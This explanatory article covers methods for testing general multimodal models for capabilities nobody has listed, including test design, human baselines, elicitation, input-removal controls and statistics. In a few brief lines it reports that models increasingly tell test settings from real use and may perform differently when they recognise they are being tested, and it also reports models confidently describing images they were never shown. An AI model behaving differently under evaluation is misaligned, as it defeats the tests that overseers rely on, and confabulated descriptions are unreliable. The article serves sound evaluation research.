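# Testing general multimodal models for abilities nobody has thought to look for

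## Why is there no complete list of tests for a general multimodal model?

A general multimodal model is a single AI model that handles several kinds of data, such as text, images, audio and video, and takes on new tasks without retraining. Users give it a task through a prompt, which can be a written instruction, a photograph, a recording or a mixture of these. For example, a user can show the model a photo of a bus timetable and ask when the last bus leaves, then play it a recording of a rattling engine and ask what is wrong. The model's developers need not have planned for either request.

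A general multimodal model is awkward to test because a test measures performance on a task that somebody has specified, and users specify many of this model's tasks, often after release. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research with contributions from over 100 experts, uses the term "open-ended domains" for settings with a very large set of possible scenarios. Developers typically cannot anticipate and test every use of a system in such a setting.

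Older vision systems had a much milder form of the problem. *CLIP*, OpenAI's January 2021 post introducing the model of that name, criticizes standard vision models for being "good at one task and one task only". Its example is a model trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs labeled by over 25,000 workers. Such a model can only sort pictures into 1,000 categories. To make it do another task, an engineer has to assemble a new dataset, add a new output layer and train the model further on the new examples.

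Developers who wanted a new capability had to collect labelled examples of it, and they could make a test with little extra work by holding some of those examples back from training. These tests were imperfect, and models with high benchmark scores often did badly on stress tests. But everyone knew what task the system was meant to do, even if they were unsure how well it did it. When a model can be prompted to do a new task, nobody needs to collect a dataset for it, so the examples that would have served as a test may never be gathered.

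Some definitions are needed before going further:

- A **capability** (or ability) is a kind of task that a model can do at a stated success rate under stated conditions. "Can read handwriting" means little until someone says how often, and from what sort of scan.
- A **targeted test** is a set of items, a scoring rule and controls that together show whether a model has one named capability.
- A **benchmark** is a published, fixed set of items for comparing models. ImageNet has long served as one.
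- **Elicitation** is the effort that people spend on getting a model to show what it can do, through better prompts, tools, repeated attempts or fine-tuning. A low score may mean that the capability is missing, or only that the elicitation was poor.

### CLIP, a classifier made of captions

CLIP is an early and limited relative of today's models. It takes in images and text, and its only output is a score for how well a caption fits an image. It is still a good first case because its mechanism is simple and its developers openly discussed what they might be failing to test.

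OpenAI trained CLIP on images paired with text from across the internet. For each image, the training task was to pick out, from 32,768 randomly sampled snippets of text, the one that had really accompanied it. Two networks do the work. One turns an image into a list of numbers, the vector I, and the other turns a caption into a vector T of the same length. Training pulls the vectors of true pairs together and pushes those of false pairs apart. To classify a picture, a user writes any number of captions, and the model assigns caption k the probability

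p(k) = exp(s · I·T_k) / Σ_j exp(s · I·T_j)

where I·T_k is the similarity of the two vectors (their dot product, with both scaled to length one), s is a constant learned in training, and the sum runs over all the captions on the user's list.

A dogs-and-cats classifier uses the captions "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", and picks the one with the higher probability. Changing the captions to "an empty car park" and "a crowded car park" makes a different classifier. Someone who knows nothing about machine learning can do this in seconds. In zero-shot use like this, the model works from an instruction, without examples or training for that task.

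CLIP's probabilities sum to one over whatever captions the user supplies, so one caption can come out ahead even when all are wrong, and adding a caption can change the test result for the same picture. OpenAI saw this with photographs of faces. When the captions were race labels plus a handful of offensive terms such as "criminal" and "animal", the model put about 32.3% of the images of people aged 0–20 into the offensive categories. When the researchers added the word "child" to the list, the share fell to about 8.7%.

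Since CLIP had no fixed task, its developers had to decide which uses to test. They ran it on over 30 existing datasets, covering tasks such as reading text in images, recognising actions in video and guessing where a photograph was taken. When they discussed the model's broader impacts, they chose to test surveillance because it is socially sensitive. It is sensible to choose tests by how much an ability would matter to society, but this depends on somebody thinking of the concern first.

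The researchers built one of the surveillance tests themselves, from 515 images in 12 sequences of outdoor camera footage. In the easy form, CLIP had to choose the right description of the scene from at least six captions written by the researchers. It gave the right caption the highest score for 91.8% of the images, a measure called top-1 accuracy. In the harder form, the researchers added a caption that was close but wrong, such as "parking lot with red car" for a parking lot with a white car. Accuracy fell to 51.1%, and CLIP chose the close but wrong caption 40.7% of the time. Those two figures add up to 91.8%, so CLIP apparently recognised the general scene as often as before but could not reliably identify the detail. On a separate task, it did about as well as random guessing at detecting whether a small feature, such as a person in the corner, was present.

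Each of these figures describes CLIP's ability to classify surveillance footage under different conditions, so the definition of a capability should include the conditions. A developer who tested only the easy form would have overstated what the model could do for a security company, or would have dismissed the model after testing only the small features.

On the celebrity test, by contrast, the model did better than one might have expected. *Evaluating CLIP* (Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up by OpenAI researchers, reports that CLIP matched photographs of celebrities to the right name 59.2% of the time when choosing among 100 names, where guessing would give 1%. It scored 43.3% with 1,000 names and 42.2% with 2,000. The researchers used no task-specific training data; CLIP had learned to link faces with names from captioned pictures on the web. OpenAI pointed out that production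 face-recognition systems did much better, so the result was no great threat in itself. But a tester would hardly have predicted this ability from CLIP's other results, since the model was only slightly better than random guessing at counting the objects in an image or judging how close the nearest car was.

Agarwal and colleagues wrote that general multimodal models may be able to do a great many things, and that much of this is discovered only when somebody tests for it. At the end of their discussion of broader impacts, CLIP's developers asked the research community for, among other things, suites of tests for systems like CLIP, so that researchers could characterise capabilities earlier in development. They did not suggest that any suite would be complete. Agarwal and colleagues went further and argued that task-based tests, however many, are insufficient for deciding whether a model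 is suitable for deployment, because they leave out the context of use and the people affected.

These scores are too old to show what a current model can do with a camera feed. The use that worried OpenAI's researchers has since become a product. In *Machine Surveillance is Being Super-Charged by Large AI Models* (2025), Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union, a US civil-rights organisation, contrasted older video analytics, which detect a narrow set of objects after laborious training, with newer systems that take requests in everyday speech. His examples include "text me if the dog jumps on the couch" and an alert "if someone is behaving suspiciously". The system will accept both requests, but a tester could build a decent test only for the first, because there is no agreed right answer for what counts as suspicious behaviour.

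### Skills that nobody has called on

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic argued in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) that large models' overall performance is predictable but their performance on specific tasks can be unpredictable. As developers add data, computing power and parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training), a model's average error on broad data falls smoothly, but its performance on a specific task need not improve smoothly. On three-digit addition, versions of the language model GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters were right less than 1% of the time, compared with 8% for a version with 13 billion and 80% for the one with 175 billion. A list of tests can therefore go out of date as models grow, because a test that looked pointless for last year's model may matter for this year's.

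They wrote that because a large model accepts arbitrary inputs on arbitrary subjects, certain capabilities or even "entire areas of competency" may stay unknown until someone happens to provide an input that draws on them. They thought a model's creators and users might be unaware of most of what it can do.

One of their two illustrations was AI Dungeon, a text game whose makers had fine-tuned GPT-3 for fantasy role-play. With the right inputs, players got it to discuss any topic, which gave them general access to GPT-3 through what looked like a single-purpose product. A tester who examined it only as a game would have missed nearly everything it could do.

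For the second illustration, the researchers tested whether language models could predict recidivism, meaning whether a defendant will offend again. They chose this task because people did not typically use language models for it and because they thought nobody should. Their data came from records on more than 7,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, which also included scores from COMPAS, a commercial risk-assessment algorithm. They gave language models of increasing size short descriptions of defendants and asked for a prediction. Accuracy rose with size, and the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, reached 63%, compared with 66% for COMPAS. It also reproduced a racial bias. When the description mentioned race, the model wrongly predicted reoffending 2.21 times as often for Black defendants as for white ones, compared with 1.92 times for COMPAS.

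The experiment shows that a model could come close to a purpose-built tool on a task its developers had not aimed at, and that this went unnoticed until someone wrote the prompt. However, an accuracy of 63% is modest, COMPAS is itself an unreliable predictor, and the researchers warned about errors in the data. The experiment also gives little indication of how many more such cases there are. Ganguli and colleagues thought it likely that large language models had many other undiscovered skills, but they inferred this from a few examples, and it is hard to see how anyone could have counted such skills. They had found this one in much the same way as OpenAI's researchers found the celebrity one, by thinking of a troubling use and trying it. As a more ambitious remedy, they proposed evaluation tools that search for new capabilities, for instance across many prompts, instead of only scoring models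 on fixed datasets of known ones.

The models in that work are obsolete too, but newer models are still uneven in ways that make them hard to survey. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues described leading systems as "jagged", strong on expert-level questions in mathematics and science but still struggling with some tasks that seem simpler. One of their examples was counting the objects in an image, which CLIP had also failed at five years earlier. They also wrote that models increasingly distinguish test settings from real use, a newer problem that means testing before deployment may miss even a capability that is on the list.

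### Counting the cells

A developer might try to avoid these problems by laying out every test in a grid. The numbers that follow are invented and on the low side.

A model that accepts text, images, audio and video can be prompted with any one of them or any mixture, which gives 2⁴ − 1 = 15 combinations of input. If it can perform 12 operations, say describe, classify, count, locate, compare, transcribe, translate, summarise, predict, edit, generate and explain, and produce four types of output, there are 15 × 12 × 4 = 720 kinds of task to test. A model that can count cells on a microscope slide may not be able to count cars in a car park, so the tests also need to cover different subjects, and 30 subject areas bring the total to 21,600. If a team needed one week to build and check each test, the full set would take about 415 years.

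Plenty of those cells are dull or meaningless, and a large enough budget could shrink the 415 years. The worse trouble is that the grid has no natural end:

- **New types of data multiply it.** A fifth type of input raises the number of combinations from 15 to 31 and the total to 44,640.
- **Operations chain together.** A user can ask a model to transcribe a recording and then compare it with a chart. Replacing the 12 single operations with all 144 ordered pairs gives 259,200 cells, and nothing limits a request to two steps.
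- **Cells have insides.** Both forms of the CCTV test belong in the same cell (image and text in, classify, text out, security), and CLIP scored 91.8% on one and 51.1% on the other.
- **The axes are only as good as the designer's vocabulary.** An operation that nobody has named has no row. Output types can mislead as well: a designer would file video under "generate", and researchers later found that a video generator could do vision tasks.

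In practice, developers test only the cells that seem likely to matter. This is reasonable, and every real test suite does it, but developers have to choose before they know what the model can do in the cells they drop. For a model trained to match web pictures with their captions, identifying a face from a list of 100 names would have been an easy cell to leave out. OpenAI tested it because its researchers were already worried about surveillance.

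## How is a test for one suspected capability designed?

A test for a suspected capability needs items, a scoring rule and controls. The steps for designing one are much the same whatever the capability is, so this section uses a single invented example. People filling a bottle at a tap can often tell by ear when it is nearly full, and the example tests whether a general multimodal model can do the same from a sound recording. All numbers given below for this test are made up.

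There is a physical reason to think it possible. Pouring makes the air above the liquid ring a little like an organ pipe, at a frequency of roughly

f = c / 4L

where c is the speed of sound (about 343 metres per second) and L is the depth of air left in the vessel. As the vessel fills, L shrinks and the pitch rises. In a glass 20 cm tall, going from 20% to 80% full cuts L from 16 cm to 4 cm and raises the pitch from about 540 Hz to about 2,100 Hz.

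### The hypothesis and the bar

The test needs a claim specific enough to be proved wrong. One such claim is that, given the last three seconds of a pour and the vessel's height in writing, the model picks the right fill level from 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% more often than chance, and does so because of the sound. "The model can hear how full a vessel is" would be too vague. The prompt states the height because pitch alone is ambiguous. A 5 cm cup that is 20% full and a 20 cm glass that is 80% full both have 4 cm of air above the liquid.

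Before running the model, the testers write down what they will count as success, because a team that chooses its threshold after seeing a score of 41% can call that score a success or a failure as it likes. They will call the capability detectable if the whole 95% interval around the model's accuracy lies above 25% and accuracy drops clearly when they remove the sound. They will call it useful, for example in an app that tells blind people when to stop pouring, if accuracy reaches 80%.

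The testers also have to choose how the model will answer. Multiple choice is easy to score, but a model can gain marks by guessing or ruling out implausible options. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) avoided it for that reason in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, a benchmark of what people infer at a glance from a picture or video clip, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones. The model answers in its own words, and a second model grades the answer against a human-written reference and a list of criteria, all of which the answer must meet. Because the grader can also make mistakes, the researchers regraded five models' answers with graders from two other companies. Each pair of graders agreed on more than 95% of items. In the pouring test, the answer is one of four numbers, and multiple choice is acceptable as long as the testers allow for guessing.

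### Collecting the items

The testers record 200 new clips, filling each of 50 vessels to all four levels. They weigh the vessel after every pour, so the right answer does not depend on anyone's hearing. Each vessel appears once at each level, so the model cannot infer the level from the vessel's height alone. In clips from the web, vases might mostly be half full and shot glasses full to the brim, and a model could score well by knowing how people use glassware. The testers also cut every clip to three seconds so that the model cannot infer the level from the clip's length, since a fuller vessel takes longer to fill at a steady rate.

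Placing the levels closer together makes the test harder, much as CLIP's near-miss captions did. A test with only 10% and 90% would be easier, and passing it would support a weaker claim.

New recordings also keep the answers out of the training data. A model may already have learned from both an existing video and its title, such as "filling my 2-litre jug to the brim". Public material gives less protection. Guo and colleagues wrote new questions about pictures and clips from public archives, and concede that a model may have seen some of those images. Even new items give this protection only while the testers keep them private.

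The reference answers also have to be right. A kitchen scale can confirm them for pouring, but many capabilities have no such instrument. *VIALS* (Lau, Udumulla and colleagues, 2026) relied on experts to check the answers to its 161 questions about images from life-science laboratories, such as gels, cell counts and maps of DNA. One expert wrote each question, and at least one other answered it without seeing the first expert's answer, taking 16 minutes on average. The researchers kept a question only if the answers agreed or the experts reached a consensus on review. They also checked that the tasks were not already online.

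Checking like this eliminates many items. The annotators for *Humanity's Sixth Sense* wrote 3,466 tasks, and three rounds of review left 1,164, then 559, then 522. Reviewers made most of the cuts in the first round, when they removed tasks whose answer was plainly visible in the picture and tasks whose answer they could not agree on. Software can draft items faster, but that makes the checking more important.

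### Chance and human baselines

With four equally common levels, guessing scores 25%, and so does always answering "40%". If half of the clips had been 80% full, always answering "80%" would have scored 50%, so the baseline would have had to be 50%.

Human performance is the other reference point. If twelve listeners average 70% on the clips, the recordings carry enough information for the task, and the model's score can be compared with theirs. If the listeners averaged only 28%, a low score from the model would be little evidence that it lacked the ability, because the microphone might not have captured the necessary information.

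*Humanity's Sixth Sense* shows the value of a human baseline. Twenty annotators answered its 522 tasks under the same free-form conditions as the models and got 93.1% right. The best of the 25 models, GPT-6 Astra, got 53.6% (±4.1 points). Without the human score, a reader might have taken that result as a sign that the questions were obscure or badly written. Gemini 4 Argon later took first place on Scale Labs' leaderboard for the benchmark with 55.4% (±4.2 points). The margins are too wide to tell which of the two models is better, but both clearly scored below the annotators.

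I would still be careful with the 93.1%.

Reviewers admitted a task only when they all agreed on its answer, so a high human score is partly a result of how the tasks were chosen. The score does not measure how well people interpret an arbitrary scene. Guo and colleagues say that the results on guessing people's intentions and feelings show agreement with the annotators, who may come from a narrow section of society.

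It also matters which humans set the baseline. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games that scores players by how few actions they need, and its makers first used the second-best human as the baseline. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in at least one level, an unlucky early choice could put the minimum number of actions out of reach however well someone played afterwards, so a baseline that strict partly reflected luck. For the pouring test, the average score of the twelve listeners is a safer baseline than the best score.

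### How hard to try

Under-elicitation occurs when a model can do a task but the testers' prompts, tools or settings fail to bring that ability out. In the pouring test, the testers could give the model only the clip and the question. They could also add a hint to listen for rising pitch, let the model write code that plots the frequencies in the recording, or fine-tune it on other pouring clips.

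Lau and colleagues measured how much difference tools make. They first gave models only the image and the question, then let the same models run code to crop, enlarge and measure the same images. The models ran this code inside a harness, which is software that lets a model work in a loop of actions.

| Model | Harness | Image and question only | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenCode | 26.5% | 40.4% |
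| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 26.5% | 49.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | OpenCode | 24.4% | 65.8% |
| Kimi K3 | OpenCode | 20.9% | 64.2% |
| GLM-4.6V | OpenCode | 10.8% | 7.0% |

Tools reversed the order of the leading models, and changing the harness alone changed GPT-5.6 Sol's score by almost nine points. GLM-4.6V scored lower with tools. The runs with tools also used 10 to 432 times as many tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes), which is why Lau and colleagues treat the score without tools as the main one. A trained scientist reads such an image in minutes without software, and the extra tokens would be expensive for a laboratory with hundreds of thousands of images.

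Both columns show a real capability under stated conditions. A model that computes a spectrum and applies f = c / 4L is hardly hearing the water in the ordinary sense, but the difference would not matter to someone using a pouring app. Testers should decide which capability they want to measure and report the setting with the score.

Less obvious settings can also affect the result. When Guo and colleagues raised the maximum number of still frames that GPT-6 Astra received from each video from 10 to 500, its accuracy on the video tasks rose by 17.9 points. Someone who had stopped at 10 frames could easily have attributed the lower accuracy to the model instead of the frame limit.

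*AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, an essay by a former OpenAI employee, argues that companies testing for dangerous abilities should fine-tune a version of the model for the dangerous task, because otherwise they underestimate what the model could be made to do. According to the essay, only OpenAI had committed to this, and its public reports did not make clear that it was following through. However, fine-tuning can teach a skill as well as reveal one. If the pouring model reached 85% after training on 10,000 clips, that would be strong evidence of what a determined user could build, but rather weak evidence of what the model can do as released.

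A model may also perform differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

### Taking the input away

The hypothesis is that the model succeeds because of the sound, but accuracy alone cannot establish this. So the testers run all 200 questions again with the same prompts and no sound. In this input-removed control, the model scores 27%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, a Stanford University study, found that well-known benchmarks do very badly on this control. They ran four models, two from Google and one each from OpenAI and Anthropic, on six benchmarks of image and video understanding, first normally and then with the pictures left out and the prompts unchanged. For each model and benchmark they computed

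mirage score = accuracy without the images / accuracy with the images

Without the images, the models kept 70 to 80% of their accuracy on average. The share ranged from 60 to 99% across benchmarks, with medical benchmarks at the upper end. The models often described the missing image in detail, so reading their explanations would not have exposed the problem.

The ratio overstates the models' ability to answer without images because it includes lucky guesses. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of college-level questions with four options each, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 answered 829 of 1,730 questions (47.9%) correctly without images and 76.0% with them, a ratio of 63%. Subtracting the 25% expected from guessing leaves 22.9 and 51.0 points and lowers the ratio to about 45%, which is still high for a test of vision.

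Much of the leaked information is in the wording of the questions. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on 100,000 questions and answers from a chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. The model learned patterns in the benchmark's questions and could not have diagnosed a patient, yet on held-out questions it beat the leading multimodal models, and radiologists by more than 10% on average.

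The wording of the control also matters. When the researchers told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for its best guess, its accuracy was lower on all three benchmarks they tried than when they simply left the image out. A control that announces the missing input may therefore miss part of the leak. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, GPT-6 Astra's score fell from 53.6% to 6.6% without the pictures, but the instructions for the blind run told the model not to guess if it lacked information, so the 6.6% may be too low. The leak is probably still small, because free-form answers leave less room for luck than multiple choice, and the model got only 4 of the 522 tasks right on all three blind attempts.

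How much the image adds also varies by subject. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports that the image raised accuracy by between 1.2 and 77.3 percentage points across ten domains. A benchmark that passes the control as a whole may contain a section that fails it, so the testers should run the comparison for each section.

Deleting every question that a model gets right without the image also removes sound questions that the model guessed correctly. Asadi and colleagues filtered three benchmarks this way, dropping a question if any of three models answered it correctly without the image, and lost about three quarters of each benchmark. If three models guess independently among four options, at least one of them is right 1 − 0.75³ = 58% of the time. The filter also keeps questions on which the models' initial guesses are wrong. On the filtered version of one five-option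 benchmark, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4%, below the 20% expected by chance. The researchers accept that the filtered scores are useful only for comparing the models used for the filtering.

The control works on the whole set of items and can show only a limited amount about any single answer. As *Mirage Probes* (2026) points out, nobody can tell from an output alone whether the model used the image, and a model that gives the same answer with and without the image may have used it when it was present.

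Removing the sound shows that the model used something in the recording, but not that it used pitch. The testers in the pouring example therefore add two more controls. First, they replace each clip with noise that matches its changes in loudness, to see whether loudness alone is enough. Second, they swap the clips for two fill levels of the same vessel, keep the text the same, and check whether the model's answers change with the sound.

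### One attempt or several

The model gets 82 of the 200 clips right in one attempt each, which is 41%. Whether one attempt is the right number depends on the claim. For a dangerous task, one success in ten tries may be enough to cause harm, while a laboratory wants the same right answer every time. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds (pass@k) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

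chance that all k attempts succeed = p^k

With p = 0.1 and k = 10, pass@k is 65%. One team could truthfully report that a model fails nine times out of ten, and another that the same model usually succeeds within ten tries. On a multiple-choice test, pass@k mostly measures luck. Someone guessing among four fill levels has a 94% chance of being right at least once in ten attempts.

Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), an independent version of the laboratory-image benchmark published in November 2026, shows how much the counting rule matters. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, ran each of the 161 tasks three times with code and image-inspection tools, and counted a task only if all three answers were right. The top model, Gemini 4 Carbon, solved 103 tasks, or 64%, by this rule. Kimi K3.1 Pro and GPT-6 Astra each solved about three quarters of the tasks at least once,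 but solved only 45% and 63%, respectively, all three times.

These figures also show why testers should apply the formulas to each task and then average the results, rather than put an overall average into the formulas. If every task had the same p, solving 75% at least once in three tries would imply p ≈ 0.37, and the model would get all three tries right on only about 5% of tasks. The real figures for getting all three right are around ten times higher, because the models solve some tasks almost every time and others almost never.

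More effort did not always help. Artificial Analysis found that on one task, reading a protein's weight from a gel, GPT-6 Astra enlarged the image once and answered correctly in six turns. Grok 4.7 took 27 turns, looked at 20 images and got it wrong, apparently because it measured the position of the printed label instead of the faint spot beside it.

### How sure is 41%?

For n independent items and an observed accuracy p̂, the usual approximate 95% interval is

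p̂ ± 1.96 · √( p̂(1 − p̂) / n )

For 82 out of 200, this gives 41% ± 6.8 points, or about 34 to 48%. The whole interval lies above 25%, so the score meets the first of the two requirements for "detectable". The testers would need four times as many clips to halve the interval's width.

The clips are not quite independent, because four come from each vessel and a model that does well on one vessel may get several of its clips right. With m clips per vessel and a correlation of ρ between clips from the same vessel, the interval widens by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). If ρ is 0.1, the factor is 1.14 and the interval becomes about 33 to 49%. If the team had recorded all 200 clips with a single vessel, the results would have applied only to that vessel, and the formula could not have corrected for this.

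For the drop from 41% to 27%, the testers compare the two runs clip by clip. Suppose the model was right only with the sound on b = 58 clips and right only without it on c = 30. If the sound made no difference, these two numbers should be about equal, and

z = (b − c) / √(b + c) = 28 / √88 ≈ 3.0

A gap this large would occur by chance about three times in a thousand, so the result also meets the second requirement.

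A score of zero needs its own treatment, because the interval formula gives it a width of zero. Suppose the team had first tried something harder, asking for the volume to within 5 ml, and the model had failed on all 12 pilot clips. The largest success rate that is still compatible with this at the 95% level solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model fails all 12 attempts at a task, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is 22%. A model that succeeds one time in five could still fail all 12. The team would need 299 straight failures to lower the bound to 1%, and even then the bound would apply only to the prompts and tools the team used.

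Running more tests also makes false positives more likely. Suppose a developer runs 60 tests for abilities that the model lacks, and calls a result positive when chance alone would produce it 5% of the time. The developer should expect 60 × 0.05 = 3 false positives, and has a 95% chance of at least one. A simple remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of tests, which here means accepting only results that chance would produce less than once in 1,200 tries. The pouring score passes easily, since a guesser would get 82 or more clips right less than once in a million tries. The drop without the sound does not pass, since chance would produce it about once in 350 tries. If pouring was one of 60 candidates, the team should record fresh clips and repeat the comparison with and without sound before believing the result.

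The same caution applies to parts of a single benchmark. Guo and colleagues broke their results down by subject and reasoning setting, and they highlight that GPT-6 Astra scored 14 points lower on questions about past events when they let it reason for longer. There are 50 such questions, and the model had one attempt at each, so the fall amounts to seven questions. With so few questions, and 66 changes in the same chart, the fall could well be noise.

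### What the pouring result supports

The testers can claim that, with a plain prompt and no tools, the model gets some information about fill level from the sound of pouring, but not that it hears fill level well enough for an app. Its accuracy was 41%, where guessing would give 25%. It would score the same if it knew the answer on about one clip in five, (0.41 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 21%, and guessed on the rest. If it mostly mixes up neighbouring levels and rarely confuses 20% with 80%, it probably hears roughly how full the vessel is.

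Several findings would overturn even the modest claim. The model might also score about 41% on the noise clips with matching loudness, which would mean that it is following volume and that the test has little to do with fullness as people hear it. Somebody might find the recordings in the training data. Another team, using its own vessels and microphone, might get 27%.

The negative conclusion, that the model is not good enough for an app, is just as open to revision. The testers used only one prompt and gave the model no tools. If a better prompt or a few lines of audio-analysis code raised the score to 85%, they would have to withdraw that conclusion.

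## What can existing scores say about a capability nobody has tested?

A targeted test takes time and money to build, while most models already have scores on many benchmarks. It would save a lot of work if evaluators could use those scores to predict how a model will do on tasks that no benchmark covers. The hopeful argument for this has four steps:

1. Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others.
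2. A few underlying factors therefore account for most of the differences between models.
3. A rater can look at a new task and score how much it demands of each underlying ability.
4. Comparing those demands with a model's strengths gives its chance of success, before anyone has built a test.

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) relies on correlations between scores, while *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) relies on ratings of what tasks demand. Both studies used only text.

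### Do scores on different tests move together?

Language models' scores on different benchmarks mostly rise and fall together. Ruan and colleagues gathered the scores of 77 models from 21 families (a family is one design at several sizes) on benchmarks of general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and other subjects. They then ran a principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models, then the one that captures the most of the remaining variation, and so on. The first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation and the first three for about 97%. Ruan and colleagues also cite earlier studies of other benchmark collections, in which Ilić found one factor that explained 85% of the variation and Burnell and colleagues found three that explained 82%.

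These percentages are less reassuring than they look. The 77 models differ widely in size, and large models tend to beat small ones on most tests, so some of the correlation comes from size. The factors are also not very stable. In the supplement to the *Nature* version of *General Scales*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) note that the studies by Burnell and Ilić reached different conclusions only a few months apart, most likely because they sampled different models.

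The bigger problem is that the 97% describes only the benchmarks in the analysis. Suppose there were eight, all weighted equally, and someone added a ninth that measured an unrelated ability. The same three components would still explain 0.97 × 8 / 9 = 86% of the total variation, but none of the variation on the ninth benchmark. A capability nobody has tested could easily be unrelated to the existing benchmarks too, as CLIP's celebrity recognition seems to have been.

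### Observational scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's performance to the computing power spent on training it. Researchers normally fit one by training the same design at several sizes, which few can afford. Ruan and colleagues instead used models that other people had already trained, and called the result an observational scaling law. It has three parts:

- **Capability scores.** Each model m gets a short list of numbers, S_m, which are its values on the three components.
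- **Compute.** Within a family f, these numbers rise in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute C_m, so S_m ≈ θ_f · log(C_m) + ν_f. Families differ in how much capability they get for their compute.
- **The harder task.** Accuracy on some other task follows an S-shaped curve, accuracy ≈ σ(β·S_m + α), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) and the constants β and α belong to that task.

In their standard set-up, they fitted β and α on 47 weaker models and tested the curve on 30 stronger ones, where it predicted accuracy much better than training compute alone did. They also published predictions and checked them on 20 models that came out later. On two benchmarks for agents (models that carry out a task over many steps), they predicted GPT-4's score from models that did far worse.

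GPT-4 is long out of date, but testing newer models would not remove the method's main limitation. Estimating β and α requires the weaker models' scores on the task, so the test must already exist. Zhou and colleagues also point out that observational scaling laws can predict scores only on benchmarks that researchers have already run through the method. The hopeful argument depends on predictions for new tasks, but the laws extend only to new models.

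Existing scores could still be useful just after a team has built a test. Ruan and colleagues got almost the same curves from 12 well-chosen models as from all 47, so the team could run its new test on a dozen older models and get an idea of how the next model will do.

### Rating what a task demands

Zhou and colleagues tried to predict performance on new tasks. They wrote 18 rubrics, each for rating one demand of a question. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, spatial reasoning and understanding other people's minds, and five cover fields of knowledge. The last two cover how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would need for it. A rater uses each rubric to give a question a level from 0 to "5 or more".

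The researchers intend the levels to be absolute. Roughly, a question is at level 3 if it would take 10³ = 1,000 people to be 95% sure that at least one could answer it. The scale seems looser in practice. In one classic puzzle, Sally looks for her marble where she left it because she did not see Anne move it. The 2025 preprint suggests that this puzzle may be level 4 for understanding minds, but it would not take 10,000 people to find one who can solve it.

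The team had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, producing 289,944 ratings. On a sample, GPT-4o's ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with the levels that five people had agreed on. The ratings also suggest why some benchmarks correlate. A civil service exam meant to measure logical reasoning also had considerable demands on most of the other scales, so its scores will probably correlate with those of any benchmark that makes the same demands.

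To measure a model's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues keep only the questions on which no other demand is rated higher. They plot the model's success rate at each level and fit an S-shaped curve. The ability is the level at which the model succeeds half the time. For Llama-3.1-405B, the ability for knowledge of natural science was 4.3, based on about 3,800 questions. The model is more likely to succeed below that level, but it may still fail some easy questions. Repeating this for all 18 scales gives the model's ability profile. The profile uses only that model's results, so unlike the factors above, it does not change when researchers add other models.

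### A prediction worked by hand

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a model can read a staff rota and pick out a shift swap that breaks no rules. With an assumed slope of 1.5, the chance of success on each scale is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.5 × (ability − demand)))

| Scale | Task's demand | Model's ability | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 3 | 4.2 | 86% |
| Identifying relevant information | 3 | 3.4 | 65% |
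| Quantitative reasoning | 2 | 4.0 | 95% |

The simplest forecast is the lowest of the three, 65%. Multiplying all three gives 53%, which is probably too low because each curve already includes failures that other demands caused.

The forecast is sensitive to the ratings. If the rater had put the demand for identifying relevant information at 4 instead of 3, the forecast would have fallen from 65% to 29%. Two sensible people could easily disagree by one level about a task they have only seen described.

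For their main results, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest (a standard method that averages many decision trees) on each model's successes and failures, rather than using a hand-picked rule like this one. The forest's inputs were the 18 ratings and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess.

### How good are the predictions?

The researchers measured this with AUROC, the chance that a predictor rates a randomly chosen question the model got right as more likely to be answered correctly than one it got wrong. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect predictor scores 1. They compared the demand ratings with two predictors that work from the question's text, a fine-tuned Llama model and a predictor based on word embeddings, which turn words into lists of numbers. The figures are averages over 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate models.

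| What was new to the predictor | Demand ratings | Fine-tuned Llama | Word embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Whole tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Whole benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

The bottom row is the closest case to an untested capability. In that row, the demand ratings put the two questions in the right order three times out of four and did better than the alternatives. People seem to be poor at predicting a model's performance. Zhou and colleagues cite a forecasting challenge by Nicholas Carlini in which people predicted GPT-4's performance only marginally better than chance.

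The results are weaker for strong models. On new benchmarks, the AUROC was 0.83 for GPT-4o but only 0.71 for OpenAI's o1, the most accurate of the 15. The researchers attribute this partly to a shortage of very hard questions, since the best models still succeeded fairly often at level 5. Today's models are much stronger than o1, so the shortage has presumably worsened. A later collection of 19,535 rated items, in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026), has no items at level 5 on any scale and only a small proportion at level 4.

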